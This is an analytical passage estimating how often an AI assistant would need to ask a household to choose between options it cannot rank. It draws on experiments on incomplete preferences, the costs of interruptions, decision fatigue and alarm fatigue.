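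The assistant goes against some permissible weighting about 25 times a day when it asks 13 times rather than 38. Each time, the weightings that favor its choice outnumber the others by at least two to one, but a series of such choices can still go wrong. Hájek and Rabinowicz imagine four populations that spend their lives listening to different music. The first hears Bach, a larger one hears Strauss, a still larger one hears the saxophonist Kenny G, and a huge one hears the local army band. Under each of three permissible orderings, more listeners can make up for a slight loss of quality, but not for the drop from music to muzak. One ordering places that drop between Bach and Strauss, another between Strauss and Kenny G, and the third between Kenny G and the army band.

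Two of the three orderings favour Strauss for the larger audience over Bach, two favour Kenny G over Strauss, and two favour the army band over Kenny G. An assistant in charge of the programme would make all three changes without asking, because no more than a third of the orderings oppose any of them. It would end up with the army band, which all three orderings rank below Bach. Hájek and Rabinowicz show that a longer series can produce the same result even with far larger majorities at each step, so a stricter threshold does not remove the problem.

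The changes the assistant makes alone can't leave our household with something worse on every weighting. If at least two thirds of an evenly spread range of weights on price favours a change, the favourable weights run from one end of the range past its midpoint, 0.5. Each change is therefore an improvement at a weight of 0.5, so a series of them can't end in something worse at that weight. A series of changes can end in something worse on every ordering when the orderings contain cut-offs, as they do for music, or when there are three or more criteria and the permissible weightings fall into separate groups. As with Sartre's student, the assistant could avoid this by keeping a record of what it had turned down, since every ordering ranks Bach above the army band.

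### Which way the assumptions err

The figures of 150, 38 and 13 assume that price and quality are independent. In practice, shops and hotels usually charge more for better things, so the cheaper option tends to be worse, which leads to more conflicts and more questions. Other criteria, such as a hotel's cleanliness and its guests' reviews, tend to rise and fall together, which leads to fewer questions. The next table shows the effect of a moderate correlation of 0.5 in either direction, assuming that the differences in scores follow a bell curve. Its last row shows what happens if someone has already removed every pair in which one option dominates.

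| Questions a day, out of 300 choices | Dominance trigger | Disagreement trigger | Close-split trigger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Independent criteria | 150 | 38 | 13 |
| Criteria that rise together (0.5) | 100 | 22 | 7 |
| Criteria that pull apart (−0.5) | 200 | 64 | 22 |
| Dominated options already removed | 300 | 75 | 25 |

The last row matters because assistants rarely choose from random options. If a household has already ruled out the hotels that are both expensive and dingy, the assistant is left only with conflicts between price and quality. The dominance trigger then fires every time, and the other two fire twice as often as they do with random options.

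Firing rates also rise with the number of options. When the assistant chooses among ten hotels whose scores follow independent bell curves, the permissible weightings disagree about which is best in up to 34 per cent of cases, compared with 12.6 per cent for two hotels. Even 34 per cent is far below the dominance trigger's 90 per cent.

Other assumptions make the calculated rate too high instead. The calculation ignores ties, but many everyday options cost the same or are equally good, so the other criterion settles the choice. It also assumes that options typically differ as much on price as on quality. If prices typically differed five times as much as quality, the weightings would mostly agree on the cheaper option, and the disagreement trigger would fire for about 5 per cent of choices. The exact distribution of the scores hardly matters. The rate is 12.6 per cent if they follow a bell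 curve and 13.0 per cent if they are spread evenly between a minimum and a maximum.

The figures of 38 and 13 are probably too low for purchases and bookings, where price and quality conflict and someone has usually removed the clearly worse options already. They are probably too high for the assistant's many routine choices, where one consideration tends to outweigh the rest. The calculation also assumes that the household's range of weights is known, and it would take experiments to find out how much people actually leave unranked.

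### What counts as one decision

All these figures assume 300 choices a day, a number that depends on how we divide up what the assistant does. Wang describes two systems at opposite extremes. A self-driving car's planning module selects a path at every time step, trading off safety, comfort and progress each time. For the other system, which allocates donated livers, researchers simulated hundreds of possible rules, plotted how each balanced total deaths against fairness between regions, and left the choice to policymakers. The chosen rule then ranks patients for every liver that arrives, so people have to settle the conflict between these values only once, even though it arises with every organ.

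The assistant could also ask about whole plans, which fall between single steps and a standing policy. Suppose the household's 300 choices are steps in 30 plans of ten steps each, such as a weekend away or a week's meals. The assistant could draw up two complete versions of each plan and ask only if the weightings disagreed about which was better. A plan's scores are the sums of its steps' scores, so if the differences between steps have no favoured direction, neither do the differences between plans. The disagreement trigger would therefore still fire 12.6 per cent of the time, but for 30 plans instead of 300 steps, which is about 4 questions a day.

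This low number leaves out the many trade-offs the assistant has to settle itself to get down to two plans. It could instead work out the best plan for each permissible weighting and ask whenever those plans differed. They would differ if the weightings disagreed about even one of the ten steps, which has a probability of 1 − 0.874^10, or 74 per cent. The household would then get about 22 questions a day, each covering 1.7 disagreements on average. Grouping steps into plans saves some questions, but most of the fall from 38 to 4 comes from letting the assistant decide which plans the household sees.

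A standing policy would save far more. If the household told the assistant always to weigh price and quality equally, only one permissible weighting would remain and the assistant would have nothing more to ask. Even without an explicit policy, the assistant could learn from each answer. If the household chose the cheaper option when the tipping point was 0.5, the assistant could infer that they give price a weight of at least 0.5. The range would narrow to between 0.5 and 0.6, and the number of questions would fall from 38 a day to 19. Each further well-chosen question would roughly halve the number again.

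The choice may not justify that inference. Wang notes that someone who picks Lisbon over Barcelona may have preferred it all along, may have picked it arbitrarily, or may have come to prefer it by thinking the choice over. An observer who sees only the choice can't tell which. If the pick was arbitrary, the assistant can't learn from it how the person weighs price against architecture, and so has no basis for a policy.

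Some philosophers hold that a choice can bind the chooser, which supports a narrower kind of carry-over. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports John Broome's view that someone who chooses law over music has also decided against any music career worse than the one they turned down. They can change their mind later only by disowning the first choice. Chang thinks a person can commit to one of two options that are on a par and so create a reason to stick with it if the same decision comes up again. On either view, a couple who chose Barcelona shouldn't have to answer again when a slightly worse weekend in Lisbon comes up. Neither view provides a weighting the assistant could use to choose next month's restaurant. The assistant could ask whether an answer should apply in future, which would make the question slightly longer.

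Instructions settle many choices in advance, so the number of questions is the number of choices, times the share that the instructions leave open, times the firing rate among those open choices. If the household's instructions settled 80 per cent of the 300 choices at random, the assistant would ask about 30, 8 or 3 questions a day under the three triggers. But instructions may mostly settle choices that were easy anyway. If the assistant would have made all 240 settled choices alone under the disagreement trigger, it would still ask the household all 38 questions.

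How often the AI would ask also depends on how the person words the request. If they want the cheapest option, as with the couple's weekend, the AI has nothing to ask. "Somewhere cheap, quiet and central with a good breakfast" lists four criteria without ranking them, so the dominance trigger fires for 87.5 per cent of pairs. "The cheapest, and the quietest if prices are the same" ranks two criteria and settles nearly every choice. A limit such as "no more than 150 euros a night" removes the expensive hotels but gives no basis for choosing among the rest.

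## How often people say they cannot rank two options

Most experiments on choice can't show how often people can't rank two options, because the researchers make everyone pick one, whether or not they have a preference. A few economists and philosophers have instead let people say that they can't rank the options, or put off choosing.

### Gambles that people could skip

Nielsen and Rigotti ran the largest of these experiments for *Revealed Incomplete Preferences* (2022), recruiting over 1,300 people online, 639 of them for the main study. Participants compared gambles on whether an online dictionary's word of the day three days later would be a verb. One gamble, for example, paid $2 if the word was a verb and $14 if it wasn't. Each person made 50 comparisons, and in each could rank either gamble higher, rank the two exactly the same, or say "I don't know".

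Thirty-nine per cent of participants said "I don't know" at least once. Participants as a whole gave that answer in about 3 per cent of comparisons, and those who ever used it did so in about 7 per cent of theirs. The person who used it most gave it in 17 of 50 comparisons.

The method of payment matters because it should give people a reason to say "I don't know" only when it is true. Experimenters usually pay participants according to one of their choices, but a skipped question has no choice to pay out on. If a coin toss settled skipped questions, people who like leaving things to chance might skip even when they have a preference. If nothing depended on the answers, people might skip to save effort. Nielsen and Rigotti told participants that a program would learn from their answers which gambles they liked and then pick one for them. Guessing would mislead the program. It ignored skipped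 questions, so skipping one they could answer would teach it less. People are in much the same position with an AI assistant that learns from their answers and then acts for them.

The researchers tested whether participants had misunderstood the scheme or tried to outwit it. When participants compared a gamble with itself, 93 per cent ranked the two the same and fewer than 1 per cent said "I don't know". Participants also gave nearly identical answers under two quite different versions of the program. But when the researchers showed everyone a technical account of the program, 31 per cent skipped at least once, compared with 41 per cent of those who could choose whether to read it.

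The experiment also helps show whether choices are hard only because people lack information. Nearly half the participants were unsure how likely a verb was, so the researchers gave new groups the exact odds. Even then, 37 per cent skipped at least one comparison. Most of the difficulty seems to have come from participants not knowing how much risk they wanted to take.

In a separate group of 200 people, 76 per cent said "I don't know" at least once. Nielsen and Rigotti had made some of this group's gambles harder by hiding payoffs behind symbols or writing them as tangled sums. About half the group couldn't rank the gambles with tangled sums, and 36 per cent couldn't rank two gambles whose hidden payoffs differed. These choices would have been much easier with the hidden payoffs filled in and the sums worked out, which an assistant could often do itself. Nielsen and Rigotti think it natural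 that people would leave more options unranked when choices are more complicated, but the 76 per cent is better evidence that people will admit they can't answer than that incomparability grows with complexity.

In a second round, the same people faced the same comparisons but had to choose a gamble each time. They kept 86 per cent of the preferences they had stated when they were free to skip, but 95 per cent of people reversed at least one. Each person had stated about 45 preferences, so if people had slipped in 6 or 7 per cent of cases, about 95 per cent of them would have reversed at least one.

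### The small-improvement test with real respondents

In *Hard cases of comparison*, Messerli and Reuter (2016) gave the small-improvement test to people on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online jobs. They asked 99 people to imagine choosing between successful careers as a lawyer and as an artist, and to say whether law was better, worse, or neither better nor worse. They then added two days of holiday to the legal career and asked again. Finally, they asked whether law with the extra holiday was better than law without it. Another 105 people compared a weekly outing with friends and a weekly session of sport in the same way, with one dollar as the improvement.

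Messerli and Reuter conclude that a substantial majority of people show the pattern philosophers predicted. Their percentages, however, count only the people who had given the expected answer at the step before. As shares of everyone who took part, the figures are much lower:

| | Lawyer or artist (99 people) | Friends or sport (105 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Ranked neither option higher | 42 (42%) | about 40 (38%) |
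| Still ranked neither higher after the improvement | 33 (33%) | 24 (23%) |
| Also said that the improvement made the option better | 20 (20%) | 17 (16%) |

These are cases that philosophers picked because they are hard, yet more than half the respondents ranked the two options straight away.

Carelessness explains little of the pattern. Other participants chose between two similar law firms or two similar fitness clubs, where a small improvement should decide the choice. One of 97 participants showed the pattern for the law firms, and four of 104 showed it for the clubs.

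The share who couldn't rank the careers may be higher than 20 per cent. Thirteen people ranked neither career higher, before or after law was offered with two more days of holiday, but didn't say the holiday made law better. If they didn't care about the holiday, the test couldn't detect whether they found the careers incomparable. Nine others switched to law once it came with the holiday, and some of them may have found the careers incomparable until the two extra days settled the choice. On the other hand, the respondents had no way to say "equally good", and their answers had no effect on their lives. *Small amendment arguments* (van Hees, Jitendranath and Luttens, 2025) also shows that such patterns reveal incomplete preferences only if people's choices meet certain conditions of rationality.

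A third study gives a rare measurement of how wide the band can be. Of 155 people, 71 ranked neither a lawyer's career nor an architect's higher. Messerli and Reuter asked some of them how many more days of holiday would make them prefer law, and others how many would make them prefer architecture. The answers averaged about 11 days for law and about 7 for architecture, on a scale that stopped at 21. Together, these averages suggest a band about 18 days wide, far more than the two days in the first study.

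### Paying to put off a choice

Saying you can't choose has no consequences, so some economists have charged people for not choosing. In *Choice, deferral, and consistency* (2022), Costa-Gomes, Cueva and colleagues showed people at the University of St Andrews sets of two to five headsets. The headsets cost similar amounts but had different strengths, such as a well-known brand or a wireless connection. For each set, one group could pick a headset or choose "I'm not choosing now". At the end, the researchers drew one set at random for each person, and one participant in four won their choice of headset from it. Winners who had postponed that choice made it then, and lost £1 in one experiment or 50 pence in the other.

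About 35 per cent of the group postponed at least once, and they did so for nearly half their sets, so the whole group postponed about one choice in six on average. These figures exclude 58 people who postponed even when only one headset was on offer, since they can't have been struggling to compare. With them included, about half the group would have postponed at least once. In the first experiment, people could try on the headsets before their final choice, which might have been worth paying for. In the second they could not, and they postponed about as often.

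*Learning to Maximize (Expected) Utility* (Dohmen and Gerasimou, 2024) used a similar fee but offered gambles. In Britain and Germany, 308 people made 75 decisions each, seeing each of 15 sets of gambles five times. Of these people, 27 per cent postponed at least once, but the group postponed only 2 per cent of all decisions. In both studies a postponement cost less than a penny on average, because the fee applied only if the researchers drew that decision, so the fee can't explain why people postponed eight times as often with headsets as with gambles.

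One pair of gambles accounted for 192 of the 486 postponements. It was the same as another pair except that every chance of winning was halved, so anyone who follows the standard theory of risky choice would rank the two gambles the same way in both pairs. People postponed 3.8 per cent of the time with the original pair and 12.5 per cent with the copy, which had lower stakes and awkward probabilities like 17.5 per cent. Much of the reluctance to choose therefore came from the effort of working out the options when little money was involved, and an assistant could do that work for people.

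People's choices became more consistent with practice, but people didn't become more willing to choose. The share whose choices fitted a single ranking rose from 34 per cent in the first round to 57.5 per cent in the fifth, although they received no new information. In every round, 15 or 16 per cent put off at least one decision, and 20 people refused to choose between the awkward pair all five times. If gaps like these persist, an assistant can't assume that a person will be able to answer a question just because it has come up before.

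### Letting chance decide

Another approach is to offer people a random draw. Cettolin and Riedl (2019), in *Revealed preferences under uncertainty*, gave participants pairs of prospects with the same two possible prizes. One prospect had known odds and the other didn't. Participants could pick either or let a random device pick for them. About half used the device more than once, in a pattern that doesn't fit standard models of complete preferences. A follow-up, which Costa-Gomes and colleagues summarise, charged a small price for using the device. About half of the repeat users would never pay it, which is consistent with being unable to rank the prospects. About a third always paid, which suggests they liked the draw itself.

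In *Difficult Decisions*, Halevy, Walker-Jones and Zrill (2025) address the same ambiguity with a payment scheme under which some choices are incompatible with broad classes of complete preferences. They find that people often make such choices, and they attribute the use of chance to indifference, hedging against a bad outcome and being unable to rank the options.

People are sometimes willing to let chance decide between everyday goods. In *On the Elicitation of Weak Preferences*, Gerasimou (2021) let 138 people choose as many options as they liked from sets of gift-card bundles. Anyone who ticked everything in a set might receive one of its bundles at random. Offered two bundles, people ticked both 16 per cent of the time. Gerasimou treats this as indifference, but people who couldn't rank the bundles had no other way to say so. If exact equality between different goods is as rare as Elson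 thinks, many of these pairs were incomparable and people didn't mind which bundle they got. An AI that strictly followed the deferral rule would have asked about those pairs needlessly.

### What carries over to an assistant

The share of people who ever fail to rank two options is high in all these experiments. The share of decisions, which is closer to a firing rate, varies much more:

| Study | Options | People who did so at least once | Share of decisions |
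|---|---|---|---|
| Nielsen and Rigotti | Gambles, with an "I don't know" answer | 39% | 3% |
| Dohmen and Gerasimou | Gambles, with a fee to postpone | 27% | 2% |
| Costa-Gomes and colleagues | Headsets, with a fee to postpone | 35% | 16% |
| Messerli and Reuter | Careers and leisure, whole pattern | 16–20% | one choice each |

For the household whose assistant makes 300 choices a day, the rate at which people said they could not rank gambles implies six to nine questions a day, and the rate for headsets implies about 49. The calculated rates for the close-split and disagreement triggers, 13 and 38 questions a day, fall between these two estimates.

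The headsets are the closest match to an assistant's work, since they differ in several ways that don't reduce to money. Choosing between gambles with two or three cash prizes is much simpler than choosing a holiday or a job. But Nielsen and Rigotti aimed for gambles they expected people to have trouble ranking, and Costa-Gomes and colleagues picked headsets that were hard to compare. Much of what people delegate is easier. When one of Dohmen and Gerasimou's gambles was plainly better than the other, people postponed the choice about 1 per cent of the time. No researchers have taken a random sample of the decisions people hand to an assistant and asked them in which ones they can't rank the options.

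In *Identification of Incomplete Preferences*, Beresteanu and Rigotti (2025) developed a method for estimating limits on how incomplete preferences are when only totals are available, and applied it outside the laboratory, to Ohio's 2018 midterm elections. These limits describe a whole population of voters, so an assistant can't use them to estimate how often one voter would be unable to rank two options.

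Averages would also mislead the assistant, because people differ so much. In the main gamble experiment, 61 per cent of participants never said "I don't know", while the least decisive person said it a third of the time. At those rates, one principal would get no questions and another about 100 a day. Temperament explains part of this difference. Costa-Gomes and colleagues gave participants a questionnaire on indecisiveness, and those who postponed choices scored higher. An assistant might therefore learn more about how often it would ask from its principal's character than from the options.

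### Admitted and hidden inability

The rates in the table include only people who showed that they couldn't rank the options. Others may be just as unable to rank them and not notice. They answer readily, but could as easily have given the opposite answer.

The choices that people reversed give some evidence of this hidden inability. In Nielsen and Rigotti's study, people contradicted 14 per cent of their stated preferences when they had to choose. They did so most often for the gambles that other people most often answered with "I don't know", with a correlation of about 0.8. Nielsen and Rigotti suggest that 98 per cent of participants had incomplete preferences if reversals count. But people also make the most mistakes when two gambles are almost equally good, so mistakes could produce some of the same correlation. Even when one gamble paid more than the other whatever happened, participants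 failed to rank it higher 11 per cent of the time. With mistakes this common, we can't tell how many of the reversals reflect real gaps in people's preferences.

Some of them probably do, because people are more consistent when they don't have to choose. Among Costa-Gomes and colleagues' participants, 71 per cent of those who could postpone choosing made choices that fitted a single ranking, compared with 57 per cent of those who couldn't. *Choices without preferences* (2025), a paper in *Psychological Review*, treats complete preferences as psychologically implausible and explains several well-known oddities of human choice as the behaviour of reasonable people who lack them.

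However, inconsistent choices are too common to be a good trigger for asking, because an AI that took each one as a sign of incomparability would see incomparability in most people. *Ever since Ellsberg* (Dembo, Kariv and colleagues, 2026) analysed how 154 people divided money among three assets at many different prices. Only 20 made choices that were perfectly consistent with maximising a utility function. But for at least two-thirds of the participants, the inconsistencies were small, equivalent to wasting less than a tenth of their budget.

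How an assistant learns a person's preferences determines which kind of inability it detects. It could ask the household what range of savings would leave them undecided about the plain hotel. That range would show admitted inability, and the experiments with gambles suggest that it would be narrow for many people. Or the assistant could fit several models to the household's past bookings and ask whenever the models disagreed. This could detect hidden inability, but the models would also disagree because of slips, changes of taste, or too few bookings. Ribeiro (2025), in *Are People Maximizing an Incomplete Preference?*, reports work with Daniel Cajueiro showing that it is computationally hard to test whether a record of choices fits incomplete preferences.

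The second method would probably produce more questions, and people would find many of them easy. Someone who doesn't notice a gap in their preferences will say "Barcelona" without hesitating, even if they would have said "Lisbon" a week earlier. The rule would still require the assistant to ask. If the assistant asked only when people said they couldn't rank the options, it would avoid most of these questions, but it would also settle choices that people had never realised were open.

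## What one question costs the person who is asked

The estimates so far range from 3 to 281 questions a day for one household. The total burden also depends on how burdensome each question is, which is the subject of the objection's third premise. The burden of a question has five parts: the time to understand it, the time to decide, the time to resume the earlier task, the errors people make when they resume, and the time the AI sits idle while it waits.

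Understanding and deciding take time even if the person was doing nothing else. Resuming and errors matter only when the question broke into something, and a person who gets five questions at once has to resume only once. So if a day brings *Q* questions in *I* separate interruptions, the person spends

*Q* × (understanding + deciding) + *I* × (resuming + correcting errors).

The sum excludes the AI's idle time because that delay slows the task without taking up the person's time, unless the person is waiting for the result.

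### Interruptions of a few seconds

*Momentary Interruptions Can Derail the Train of Thought* (Altmann, Trafton and Hambrick, 2014) reports an experiment in which 300 students repeated a cycle of seven small judgements, in the order spelled out by the word UNRAVEL. On the U step, for example, they had to say whether a character was underlined or in italics. After every six steps or so, a box appeared, and the students had to type a few characters into it before carrying on from where they had left off. Typing four characters took 4.4 seconds on average. The students then went to the wrong step 5.8 per cent of the time, compared with 1.8 per cent when nothing had just interrupted them. Typing two characters took 2.8 seconds, and the error rate still rose from 2.0 to 4.3 per cent.

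The effect appeared only on the first step after the interruption, and students who went to the right step judged it as accurately as before. They lost about three-tenths of a second after the longer interruptions and no time after the shorter ones. Someone could answer an assistant in three seconds, notice no disruption, and then skip a line of the form they were filling in. At two to four extra errors per hundred interruptions, 38 questions a day would cause about one such error a day, if every question interrupted a task with steps to keep track of. People may make fewer of these errors in real tasks, since a half-completed form shows where they stopped and the students' screen did not.

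Over a longer stretch, people can make up the time they lose. In *The Cost of Interrupted Work* (Mark, Gudith and Klocke, 2008), 48 people, mostly German students, played a personnel manager answering a backlog of emails. In some rounds a "supervisor" phoned or messaged them every two minutes with a question, such as how many hot dogs to order for 240 employees. Not counting the time spent on the questions, people finished a round of 12 emails in about 20 minutes when interrupted and 23 minutes when left alone. They made no more mistakes and were just as polite, though they wrote slightly less. But they rated their stress at about 9 on a 20-point scale, compared with 7 when left alone, and reported more frustration, time pressure and effort. Each round was short, so we can't tell from this experiment whether people would get used to the questions over a working day or find them harder to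 bear.

### Where the 23 minutes come from

Popular articles say that interruptions take up far more time. According to UC Irvine's summary of a *Forbes* article, Gloria Mark, who led the email experiment, found that "it takes over 23 minutes to fully regain focus" after an interruption. Mark did report a figure of 23 minutes and 15 seconds, in an interview with Gallup and in the slides for her talk *The Challenges of Multitasking* (Mark, 2008), but it doesn't measure how long people take to regain focus.

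Mark's team followed 36 office workers for about three days each, timing what they did to the second. When people were interrupted and returned to the same work that day, they had been away from it for an average of 23 minutes and 15 seconds and had worked on about two other things in the meantime. This average doesn't measure how long they took to concentrate again once they were back.

*No Task Left Behind?* (Mark, Gonzalez and Harris, 2005), an earlier paper on 24 of these workers, reports an average gap of 25 minutes and 26 seconds before people returned to interrupted work. They turned to an average of 2.26 other pieces of work in between, and typically spent about 11 minutes on a piece of work before switching. Multiplying the two gives about 25 minutes, so other work accounts for roughly the whole gap. The standard deviation was 55 minutes, which suggests that a few long absences raised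 the average and that most people came back sooner. About half the interruptions were people's own doing, such as breaking off to check their email.

Interruptions can still do harm. Some of the workers said they had forgotten what they were doing and repeated tests they had already run. They objected most to interruptions about a different subject and found those about their current work helpful. An assistant's question about the weekend might therefore be welcome while the couple are planning it and annoying while one of them is writing a report. The email experiment doesn't support this, though. Its participants worked no faster when the supervisor's questions were about personnel matters than when they were about the office party, and their stress was about the same.

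*Disruption and Recovery of Computing Tasks* (Iqbal and Horvitz, 2007) came closer to measuring what an assistant's notification might do. Iqbal and Horvitz logged the computers of 27 colleagues for two weeks and recorded their responses to email and instant-message alerts. People responded within 15 seconds to 41 per cent of the email alerts and 71 per cent of the message alerts. They spent eight to ten minutes on the message and whatever else it led them to, then another 11 to 17 minutes getting properly back into the suspended work, partly because they cycled through other open windows first. After 27 per cent of alerts, two hours of this last phase passed without their resuming work in the window they had just been using.

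These figures overstate an alert's effect, because people would have read some of that email anyway. Iqbal and Horvitz couldn't compare the same hour with and without the alert, but they found that people opened and wrote messages at several times their usual rate after an alert took them to their inbox. Most also underestimated how long they stayed away. People returned sooner when the window they had left was still visible, so an assistant that asks its question beside the person's work should disrupt them less than one that sends them to another app.

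### When the error matters

A wrong dose of medicine may be harder to put right than a skipped line in a form. Westbrook and colleagues (2010), in *Association of Interruptions With an Increased Risk and Severity of Medication Administration Errors*, watched 98 nurses in two Sydney hospitals give 4,271 medications. Nurses made at least one clinical error, such as a wrong dose, in 25 per cent of administrations without interruptions and 39 per cent of those with three. The estimated risk of a major error rose from 2.3 per cent without interruptions to 4.7 per cent with four.

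The Sydney researchers only observed the nurses, so the interruptions may not have caused all the extra errors. A complicated prescription takes longer to prepare, which gives people more time to interrupt and the nurse more chances to make a mistake. *Effectiveness of a 'do not interrupt' vest intervention to reduce medication errors* (Berdot, Vilfaillot and colleagues, 2021) reports a randomised trial in 29 units of four French hospitals. Nurses in about half the units wore a vest asking people not to interrupt them. Their error rate was 7.1 per cent, compared with 6.2 per cent in the other units, a difference that could be chance. The vests didn't reliably reduce interruptions either, so the trial couldn't show whether fewer interruptions would mean fewer errors. But Berdot and colleagues also found no link between interruptions and errors, which casts some doubt on the Sydney result.

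An interruption in the middle of a decision may do less harm than one in the middle of a procedure. *The effect of interruption on the decision-making process* reports that interrupting people while they were weighing options did not make their choices worse overall. They seem to have remembered part of what they had learned and used it when they resumed.

### A short question and a long one

Suppose the household's assistant asks questions at the calculated rate of 13 a day for the close-split trigger or 38 a day for the disagreement trigger, and each question arrives alone. A short question might be "Plain hotel or comfortable one, 30 euros more?", shown beside whatever the person is doing. A long one might ask them to open another app and compare two complete holiday plans. The times below for understanding and deciding are guesses. The times for resuming come from Altmann and colleagues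 for the short question and from Iqbal and Horvitz's message alerts for the long one. The time allowed for errors is based on an assumed four extra slips per hundred interruptions, each taking five minutes to correct.

| | Short question | Long question |
|---|---|---|
| Understanding | 5 seconds | 1 minute |
| Deciding | 5 seconds | 4 minutes |
| Resuming | 0.3 seconds | 11 minutes |
| Correcting errors | 12 seconds | 12 seconds |
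| Cost of one question | 22 seconds | 16 minutes |
| 13 questions a day | 5 minutes | 3½ hours |
| 38 questions a day | 14 minutes | 10¼ hours |

Depending on whether they are short or long, the same 38 questions take up a coffee break or more than a working day, so the firing rate alone is a poor measure of the burden. Most of the time a long question takes is spent resuming the interrupted work. If the assistant saved all 38 long questions for one sitting, the person would resume only once, and the total would fall to about 3 hours and 20 minutes. The table also leaves out the stress that people reported in the email experiment, which would add to the burden of even the short questions.

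### People who supervise AI agents

Research on AI agents (systems that carry out multi-step tasks) has begun to measure the wait for an answer as well as the act of asking. Wang, Liu and Wang (2026), in *When Should AI Agents Ask?*, model several agents that share one person, who is available only some of the time. An agent that lacks information can search for it, ask the person, or work on parts of the task that don't depend on the answer. If the person takes 40 minutes to reply and the agent has 30 minutes of other work, it is idle for only 10 minutes, so asking early can be better when an agent has other work. The model counts the interruption from a notification separately from the time the person takes to answer. An agent that finds the information itself and withdraws its question may already have interrupted the person.

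The person may lose time while the agent is working. Pu, Cai and colleagues (2026) interviewed 12 people at a large technology company for *Too Long to Watch, Too Short to Leave*. Nearly all of them used agents several times a day. The participants found it hard to predict how long an agent would take or whether it would need them; one said it could be "within five seconds, or like an hour". Ten often watched the agent for mistakes, which felt like wasted time. Eleven switched to other work while they waited, and seven to their phones or social media, which broke up their attention. So even when the agent never asks a question, the possibility of one takes up people's attention, because they stay half-ready for it.

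Running several agents at once adds to this. *ParallelPilot* (2026) describes interviews with 14 developers who regularly do so and already found it a burden to monitor the sessions and recover each one's context after an interruption. Neither set of interviews measured the time lost, and all the participants were chosen for their heavy use of agents.

A question can also save time. In *When Should Users Check?* (Zhou, Roy and colleagues, 2025), 48 people monitored AI agents and repaired their mistakes. Tasks took 13.5 per cent less time when the agents asked for confirmation at well-chosen points along the way than when they asked only at the end, and 81 per cent of participants preferred the checks along the way. An early check leaves less work to redo, and the same would hold for a choice between incomparable options. A couple who want Barcelona would rather be asked before the assistant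 has planned three days in Lisbon.

### Decision fatigue

The burdens described so far come from handling one question and returning to other work. Decision fatigue is the idea that making many decisions in a row makes the later ones worse. It would apply even to someone who set aside an evening for the assistant's questions and had no other work to resume.

The most famous evidence comes from Israeli parole boards. Danziger, Levav and Avnaim-Pesso (2011), in *Extraneous Factors in Judicial Decisions*, analysed 1,112 rulings. The share in the prisoner's favour started each session at about 65 per cent, fell almost to zero, and returned to about 65 per cent after the judges stopped to eat. The researchers suggested that tired judges fall back on the easier decision of leaving things as they are.

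Critics pointed out that the cases didn't come up in random order. Weinshall-Margel and Shapard reported in a reply that year that prisoners without a lawyer usually went last before a break and were less likely to get parole anyway. Danziger and colleagues answered that the pattern remained when they took lawyers into account. Glöckner (2016), in *The Irrational Hungry Judge Effect Revisited*, showed by simulation that much of the drop could come from sensible planning. Favourable rulings took longer, so judges who avoided starting a long case just before a break would end each session with refusals.

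Studies in health care cover many more decisions, but they disagree. *Time of Day and the Decision to Prescribe Antibiotics* (Linder and colleagues, 2014) examined 21,867 visits for respiratory infections and found that the odds of a prescription were 26 per cent higher in the fourth hour of a clinic session than in the first. Decision fatigue could explain this, since prescribing is often easier than explaining to a patient why they don't need the drug, but so could doctors running late. *No Evidence for Decision Fatigue Using Large-Scale Field Data from Healthcare* (2025) tested for decision fatigue with an analysis plan fixed in advance and found no evidence for it. The evidence is firmer for the time and stress of interruptions, so the objector would do better to rely on those than on decision fatigue.

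### Questions with no right answer

Most of these experiments used questions with a correct answer, such as the supervisor's arithmetic question about hot dogs. A person approving a payment can compare the amount with the invoice and stop once they match. Someone choosing between Lisbon and Barcelona has to understand two options instead of one and has nothing to check them against, so there is no obvious point to stop thinking. If people keep deliberating over hard choices, as Chang observes, deciding could take much longer than the table's five seconds.

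In the model by Wang and colleagues, an agent can sometimes avoid asking the person a question by finding the answer in old orders or emails. But no record contains the answer to a hard choice unless the person has already settled it, so the AI can't save them the effort by searching.

On the other hand, answering such a question quickly does less harm than answering most others quickly, because neither option is worse. If Elson is right that people should deliberate only when it is worth the effort, they can keep the cost of choosing a hotel or a bunch of bananas close to that of the short question in the table. Sartre's student could not have answered so quickly without giving up his own judgement of what to do, which the deferral rule is meant to protect.

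## Alarm fatigue and the share of questions worth asking

A person could have time for every question and still stop paying attention to them. The objection's fourth premise is that frequent questions have this effect. The most familiar evidence for it comes from hospitals, where staff hear alarms all day. *Insights into the Problem of Alarm Fatigue with Physiologic Monitor Devices* (Drew, Harris and colleagues, 2014) describes a case that the American press reported in 2010. A patient's monitor sounded several low-heart-rate alarms before the patient's heart stopped, and nobody on the unit that day remembered hearing them. Federal investigators concluded that alarm fatigue had contributed to the death.

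### Why people stop responding

Michels, Gilbert and colleagues (2025), in *Alarm fatigue in healthcare*, reviewed 32 publications and found no agreed definition of the term. They propose one in which "repeated exposure to frequent or non-actionable alarms" strains staff and makes them respond less. An alarm is non-actionable if nobody needs to do anything about it. Their definition also covers frequent alarms that do need action, and the fourth premise is much stronger if those dull people's responses too.

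Several things could make a nurse slower to respond to alarms. Habituation is a fading reaction to a repeated stimulus, whether or not the stimulus matters, as when people who live beside a railway stop noticing the trains. A new alarm sound should restore the reaction, at least for a while. Overload means having too much to attend to at once. A nurse who hears three alarms together can go to only one, so removing any of the three would help, even a useful one. Decision fatigue, if it exists, would also come from decisions that no alarm had prompted. Finally, staff may learn that an alarm rarely means anything, which Michels and colleagues call the "Crying Wolf" effect. In that case only a more reliable alarm would help.

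Most of the studies in the review measured alarm fatigue with questionnaires, and a high score doesn't show which of these factors caused the fatigue. A low score can also be misleading, because some of the hospital staff interviewed for *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals* felt little fatigue because the alerts were so poor that they had never relied on them.

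### Why a sensitive alarm is mostly false

Suppose a ward's monitors watch for an event that needs a nurse and happens in one of every 1,000 patient-hours. The alarm catches 99 per cent of these events, and it goes off by mistake in 2 per cent of the other hours. In 10,000 patient-hours there are 10 events and 9,990 uneventful hours. The alarm sounds for 9.9 of the events and in 199.8 of the uneventful hours, so fewer than 5 per cent of the alarms are real. In general, if an event has probability *p*, and the alarm sounds with probability *s* when the event happens and *f* when it doesn't, the share of alarms that are real is

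*ps* / (*ps* + (1 − *p*)*f*).

Catching every event would barely change the share of alarms that are real. Cutting false alarms from 2 per cent of uneventful hours to 0.2 per cent would raise that share only to a third.

*Clinical Alarms in a Gynaecological Surgical Unit* reports that manufacturers deliberately set alarms to a low specificity, which means the alarms often sound when nothing is wrong. This makes sense for a monitor, because missing a cardiac arrest that could kill someone is much worse than walking down the corridor unnecessarily.

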